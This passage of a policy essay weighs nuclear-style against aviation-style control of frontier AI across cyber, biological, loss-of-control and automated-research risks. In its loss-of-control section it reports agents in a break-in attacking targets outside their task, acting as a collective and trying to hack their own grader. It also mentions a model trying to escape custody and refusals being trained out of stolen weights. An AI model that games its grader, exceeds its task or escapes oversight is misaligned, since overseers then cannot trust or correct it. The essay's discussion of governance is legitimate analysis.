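The test has no threshold for how much harm would justify the nuclear model. Suppose a model could help someone make a virus that would kill 50 million people, several times the official death toll of COVID-19. Humanity would survive, but it seems absurd to put such a danger in the same class as a plane crash. Amodei's wording could support either the aviation or the nuclear model for this case. In one passage he writes that biological weapons could threaten millions, and he uses the phrase "humanity itself" only for AI systems that misbehave on their own. Yet in a footnote he gives severe biological risk as his example of a danger that may need stricter control.

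He doesn't say how likely the catastrophe has to be, or whether to judge a model with its safeguards on. A model that refuses every dangerous request seems safe under the aviation model, but a thief who stole its weights could train the refusals away. Nuclear regulators judge plutonium by what a thief could make from it. A regulator who applied that standard to AI would test models without their safeguards, and many more of them would fail.

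In a footnote, he says biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks, partly because attackers have an advantage. His test therefore depends on more than the number of possible deaths.

Amodei also warns against writing stricter rules too early, for the same reasons that made him wait in 2024. That is a good reason to leave the details of strict control for later, but a weaker reason to postpone steps that keep strict control possible, such as protecting model weights, because passing a law later can't recover weights that have already been stolen.

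### Five criteria

Severity tells a government how much it should be willing to pay for control, but not whether it needs control or whether control would work. The wider debate suggests five questions to ask about each danger:

- How bad is the worst realistic outcome?
- Does the ability help attackers more than defenders?
- How long would defenders need to prepare?
- Would control stop the ability from spreading for that long?
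- Could outsiders check that companies and countries comply?

Control holds much better against some dangers than others. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains why by distinguishing two kinds of target. A "frontier target" is whatever the best models can do at the time, and reaching it takes more computing every year. A "fixed-capability target" is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, which gets cheaper to reach every year. An ability that first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

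Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become both more intrusive and less effective.

Applied to the four dangers on Amodei's list, the criteria give roughly these answers:

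| | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Huge damage, probably survivable | Millions of deaths or more | Possibly human extinction | Brings the other dangers sooner |
| Attackers' advantage | Disputed | Strong | Unknown; the AI itself is the adversary | Not applicable |
| Time defenders need | Weeks for large firms, years for others | Years | Unknown; depends on safety research | Leaves everyone less time |
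| Would control hold? | For months | For months, perhaps a few years | Longer, while training needs huge clusters | Longer, while few companies can do it |
| Can outsiders check? | Not once copies spread | Not once copies spread | Partly, with inspectors inside companies | Only with inspectors inside companies |

### Cyberattacks

Hacking is the risk with the strongest evidence, but it doesn't make the strongest case for nuclear-style control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that by some point between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and he puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a disaster, and attacks on hospitals and power grids could also kill people. But even $500 billion is less than half a percent of the world's annual economic output.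 By Amodei's test, this is still mostly a threat to public safety, though he expects the potential damage to keep growing.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that defenders also have advantages. For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with unusual inputs until it crashes, have found flaws at a scale no human can match. Anyone can download these tools, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. In the early years, teenagers knocked major shopping sites offline, but governments did not respond by restricting computers.

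This history is less reassuring about Claude Mythos Preview, because fuzzers only find flaws. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them, which used to take skills that few people had.

Some repairs also take far longer than a patch. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that US security agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The US government's earlier plan was to finish most of the move by 2035. Controlling models would not help much, because a mathematical method for breaking a code stays dangerous even after the government restricts access to the model that found it.

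### Biological weapons

Biology comes closest to meeting Amodei's test. A contagious virus can spread worldwide in weeks, while the fastest COVID-19 vaccines were first authorized about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Manufacturing and delivering enough doses took longer.

No one has publicly shown that a model can enable a novice to build a working weapon. Toner thought that developers' tests already supported a clear forecast that models would help novices create known pathogens, and OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still has to buy materials, gain access to specialized equipment, and learn laboratory skills that are hard to put into words. Those obstacles make an attack less likely, but they don't make an outbreak easier to stop.

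The criteria conflict when a model could help a novice make a pathogen. The danger may be grave enough for strict control, and defenses are slow to build. But the level of capability needed to give that help is fixed, so a government could tightly restrict the first model that reaches it while the cost of training another one falls.

Nuclear-style control may suit dangerous pathogens, laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA better than AI, because nobody can copy these physical things over the internet. The United States already controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts use AI to try to evade both. These measures would work against attackers using any AI model or none.

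### Loss of control

Permanent loss of human control over AI systems is the worst possible outcome because it could put everyone at risk. The most worrying evidence is the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei describes OpenAI's agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He argues that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned with what its developers wanted, could have done catastrophic damage.

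That is plausible, but it assumes that developers would make a system more capable without fixing the fault. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) rejects the idea that AI systems are in revolt but accepts that they pose risks. The incident shows that a group of agents can behave very badly for a while, but it is little evidence of whether a more capable group could keep control when people tried to take it back.

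Toner limits her argument to misuse. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of adapting to machines smarter than they are. Resilience is therefore a less promising answer to such machines. Defenders mainly need time for research on how to train AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them.

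Control could also hold for longer, because the danger comes from the most capable systems and only a few companies have the computing clusters to train them. A government could realistically decide who may do so. Guarding a finished model would be harder than guarding plutonium, because the model could try to escape. Experts also disagree about this danger more than any other, so a government would have the most trouble justifying strict control to skeptics here, even though enforcement would be easiest.

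### Automated AI research

Faster AI research shortens the time available for dealing with the other three dangers, though it hurts nobody directly. Amodei says it has made AI advance "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026.

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would require developers to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

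In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway improvement and an extremely dangerous system. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about as much time as Amodei says he wants. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

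The need for a limit depends on how much AI contributes to research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected papers written by frontier AI agents working on open-ended questions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate concerned well-defined tasks. If both results are right, AI is speeding up the parts of research where success is easy to check, and nobody knows how far that can go before the other parts hold it back.

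A compulsory waiting period would already be a limited form of strategic control, because it would restrict how a company uses its own AI system before any customer sees it. So a government doesn't have to move from the aviation model to the nuclear model all at once. It could put strict limits on using AI to build AI while leaving ordinary chatbots under rules like those for aircraft.

### Stop now, or wait for a trigger?

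Häggström thinks a waiting period is far from enough and wants AI developers to stop. He compares them to a driver going 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes slowing down, but Häggström replies that nobody knows where the edge is, so "You need to stop the car!" Pressure to act is growing. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027. *Urgent Calls To Halt AI Race Grow* (Wilkins, 2026) describes new demands for government intervention after Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving".

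The best argument for strict control now is that it may never work as well again, because the computing cluster needed for any given AI capability keeps shrinking.

Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He argues that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. That seems fair, but the point about other countries is harder to dismiss, because an American law would stop only some of the developers. The United States and China have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is a much smaller commitment than letting each other's inspectors into data centers. Anyone who wants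 a halt now should probably put most of their effort into ways to verify that other countries comply.

Others would tighten control only as the danger grows. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a published scale of hazard levels, modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Within six months, government agencies would set the levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff do in weapons factories. The framework compares AI to nuclear materials, but it mainly borrows graded safeguards from nuclear practice. Grading makes sense because a regulator can move a model up one level without having to decide whether it threatens all of humanity.

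Strict controls still have to take effect before the ability spreads. Suppose a closed model crosses the threshold for strict control and open-weight models are six months behind. If officials take two months to confirm the result and three more to get the controls working, the controls will be in place for only one month before open-weight models catch up. For biology, the trigger would therefore have to depend on suggestive rather than conclusive results from tests of unreleased models.

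### Restriction to buy time

Toner would use restrictions to delay the spread of a dangerous ability, without expecting to prevent it. She calls the time between a clear forecast of the ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use this time to prepare, and governments can lengthen it by forecasting better and slowing the spread a little.

Suppose forecasters can see an ability coming six months before the best closed model has it, and open-weight models match it six months after that. Defenders then have a year to prepare, so if hospitals need three years to secure their systems, they will be exposed for two. Delaying the open-weight release by a year would cut the exposure to one year. A permanent ban would in theory remove it, but regulators would have to enforce the ban against more and more people as training got cheaper.

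Toner suggests using that time for training at companies that run critical infrastructure, new defensive software, broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

Toner's approach is hard to carry out when the best open-weight models are Chinese, because an American law could delay them only indirectly, for example by limiting chip sales or distillation. She also admits that it may fail if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive at once. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

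She thinks some of the dispute is a misunderstanding. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of only a year or two, and to worry at least as much about losing control of AI as about terrorists. They talk about terrorists because that risk sounds more respectable. Listeners then hear a demand for permanent surveillance and oppose it.

### Resilience in place of nonproliferation

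Kapoor and Narayanan go further than Toner and would make resilience the main defense. Their earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, puts the burden on toolmakers instead of wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs, and the June order had all three.

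They accept some restrictions, including chip export controls, which they regard as modest, and voluntary testing before release, which they think could give defenders useful time. But they object to relying on nonproliferation. Rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that insisted on containment would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable models over the internet, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of strict control to say in advance where they would stop. And if one technical breakthrough made training much cheaper, the whole defense could fail at once, with no other safeguards in place.

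Resilience has a practical weakness. It requires legislators, agencies, hospitals, utilities and many others to do their jobs well, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who admit the problem, describe the federal government as sclerotic. A president can restrict five companies with a few letters, but nobody can secure thousands of hospitals that way. Money may help. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, according to Woollaston's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026).

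Their essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change the labor market slowly but thinks its dangers are abnormal because new abilities surprise even the developers. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, criticizes their position more broadly. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that society adopts AI slowly in high-stakes work, such as predicting sepsis in hospitals. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. While hospitals studied approved products, doctors started asking ChatGPT, and one study found that 76% used it for clinical decisions. The paper also argues that the most important adopters are the AI developers, who face few rules and know the tools better than anyone. This reply is strong for automated AI research, because slow adoption in hospitals offers no protection there.

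The AI Futures Project also doubts that monitoring and auditing will keep working as AI improves. In ordinary computer security, defenders assume they know which systems are on their side. An intelligence agency can't assume that about its spies, so it works hard to make sure they are loyal. People overseeing AI systems much more capable than themselves would have to do the same.

The two sides also disagree about uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project compares this with early 2020, when some commentators dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. It argues that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none. That is right, but it supports preparation more clearly than it supports any particular restriction.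 Legislators also can't infer from one correct warning how often such warnings come true.

Kapoor and colleagues' views in their November essay are somewhat closer to those of their critics. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, and plan to test regularly for early warnings. But they still expect capable models to remain widely available, and conclude that resilience "must become central".

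### Who would hold the power?

Nuclear-style control would give a few officials power over the most useful technology of the time. Amodei himself doubts that either governments or companies can safely be given full control of AI, and points out that the East India Company took on the powers of a state. He proposes that anyone facing a government lawsuit or penalty should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in that case. If the government kept the strongest models for itself, nuclear-style control would conflict with this proposal. A tax office could then build its case with a model that the taxpayer's lawyer was forbidden to use. A law could prevent this by barring agencies from using restricted models against citizens, or by giving those citizens supervised access to the same models.

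Leaving the decisions to companies is also risky. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that September's White House accord relies on voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

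Strategic control also makes secrecy and favoritism more likely. Officials have good reason to hide the details of a test involving pathogens, but little reason to hide the standard for deciding who may use a model. Without a public standard, a company that loses its license can't tell whether it failed the test or displeased the president. When the government chose OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6, the restriction lasted two weeks, but under permanent control such choices could decide which businesses survive.

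The worst political danger may be a race between governments. American law kept plutonium out of private hands but didn't limit how much the government made, and the US stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the 1960s. Amodei thinks AI could reshape geopolitics even more than nuclear weapons did, and officials who agree with him would have a strong reason to take over the best models and build stronger ones. Rival governments would notice and might do the same. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are already misdirecting AI policy. A government that wants strict control for safety would need to accept limits on its own AI projects as well.

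### What could governments prepare now?

Several preparations make sense even if strict control never becomes necessary. The most urgent is protecting the weights of the strongest models from theft, because every other form of control depends on it. Developers would pay for this protection, and government security staff could test it by trying to break in.

Legislators could also write an emergency law in advance. It would state the dangers that justify strict control, the evidence officials need and the measures they may take. A judge with a security clearance would review each order within days. The United States has had a court for secret intelligence matters since 1978, but it usually hears only the government's side. A court reviewing AI orders would also need to hear from the developer's lawyers. Such a law would still restrict people before any harm occurred, but it would address one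 of Kapoor and Narayanan's main complaints by no longer bypassing democratic lawmaking.

The government would need its own testers, including biologists who can examine a model with its safeguards off. If it had to rely on the developer's results, it could not tell when the trigger was met.

Verification needs the most research. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Within one country, Amodei's embedded evaluators could check whether a company was using a new model for research during a waiting period. They would have access similar to an employee's, like the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Toner thinks features built into chips might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China, but she doubts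 they would stop terrorists.

### How could control be relaxed later?

Governments find it easier to impose controls than to give them up. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, sought guaranteed access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions undid most of this, but the reversal took most of a decade, and companies and programmers had to fight for it. The same technology now protects online banking.

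An AI law could make officials more likely to relax restrictions by stating the conditions for doing so at the start. Each restriction could lapse unless officials justified it again, as emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act do. Officials would have to lift a restriction if tests showed the model was less dangerous than they had feared, or if defenders had finished the work the delay was meant to allow. They should also lift it once anyone can download an equally capable model, because the restriction would then stop only people who obey the law.

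The government could loosen control in stages. Vetted defenders would get a model first, then the public would get it with safeguards, and the developer could publish the weights last, because that can't be undone.

These conditions suit hacking and biological threats, where officials can count patched systems or stockpiled respirators. They are much harder to write for loss of control, because researchers would have to show that a system more capable than its testers will keep doing what people intend, and they have not agreed on a test for that.
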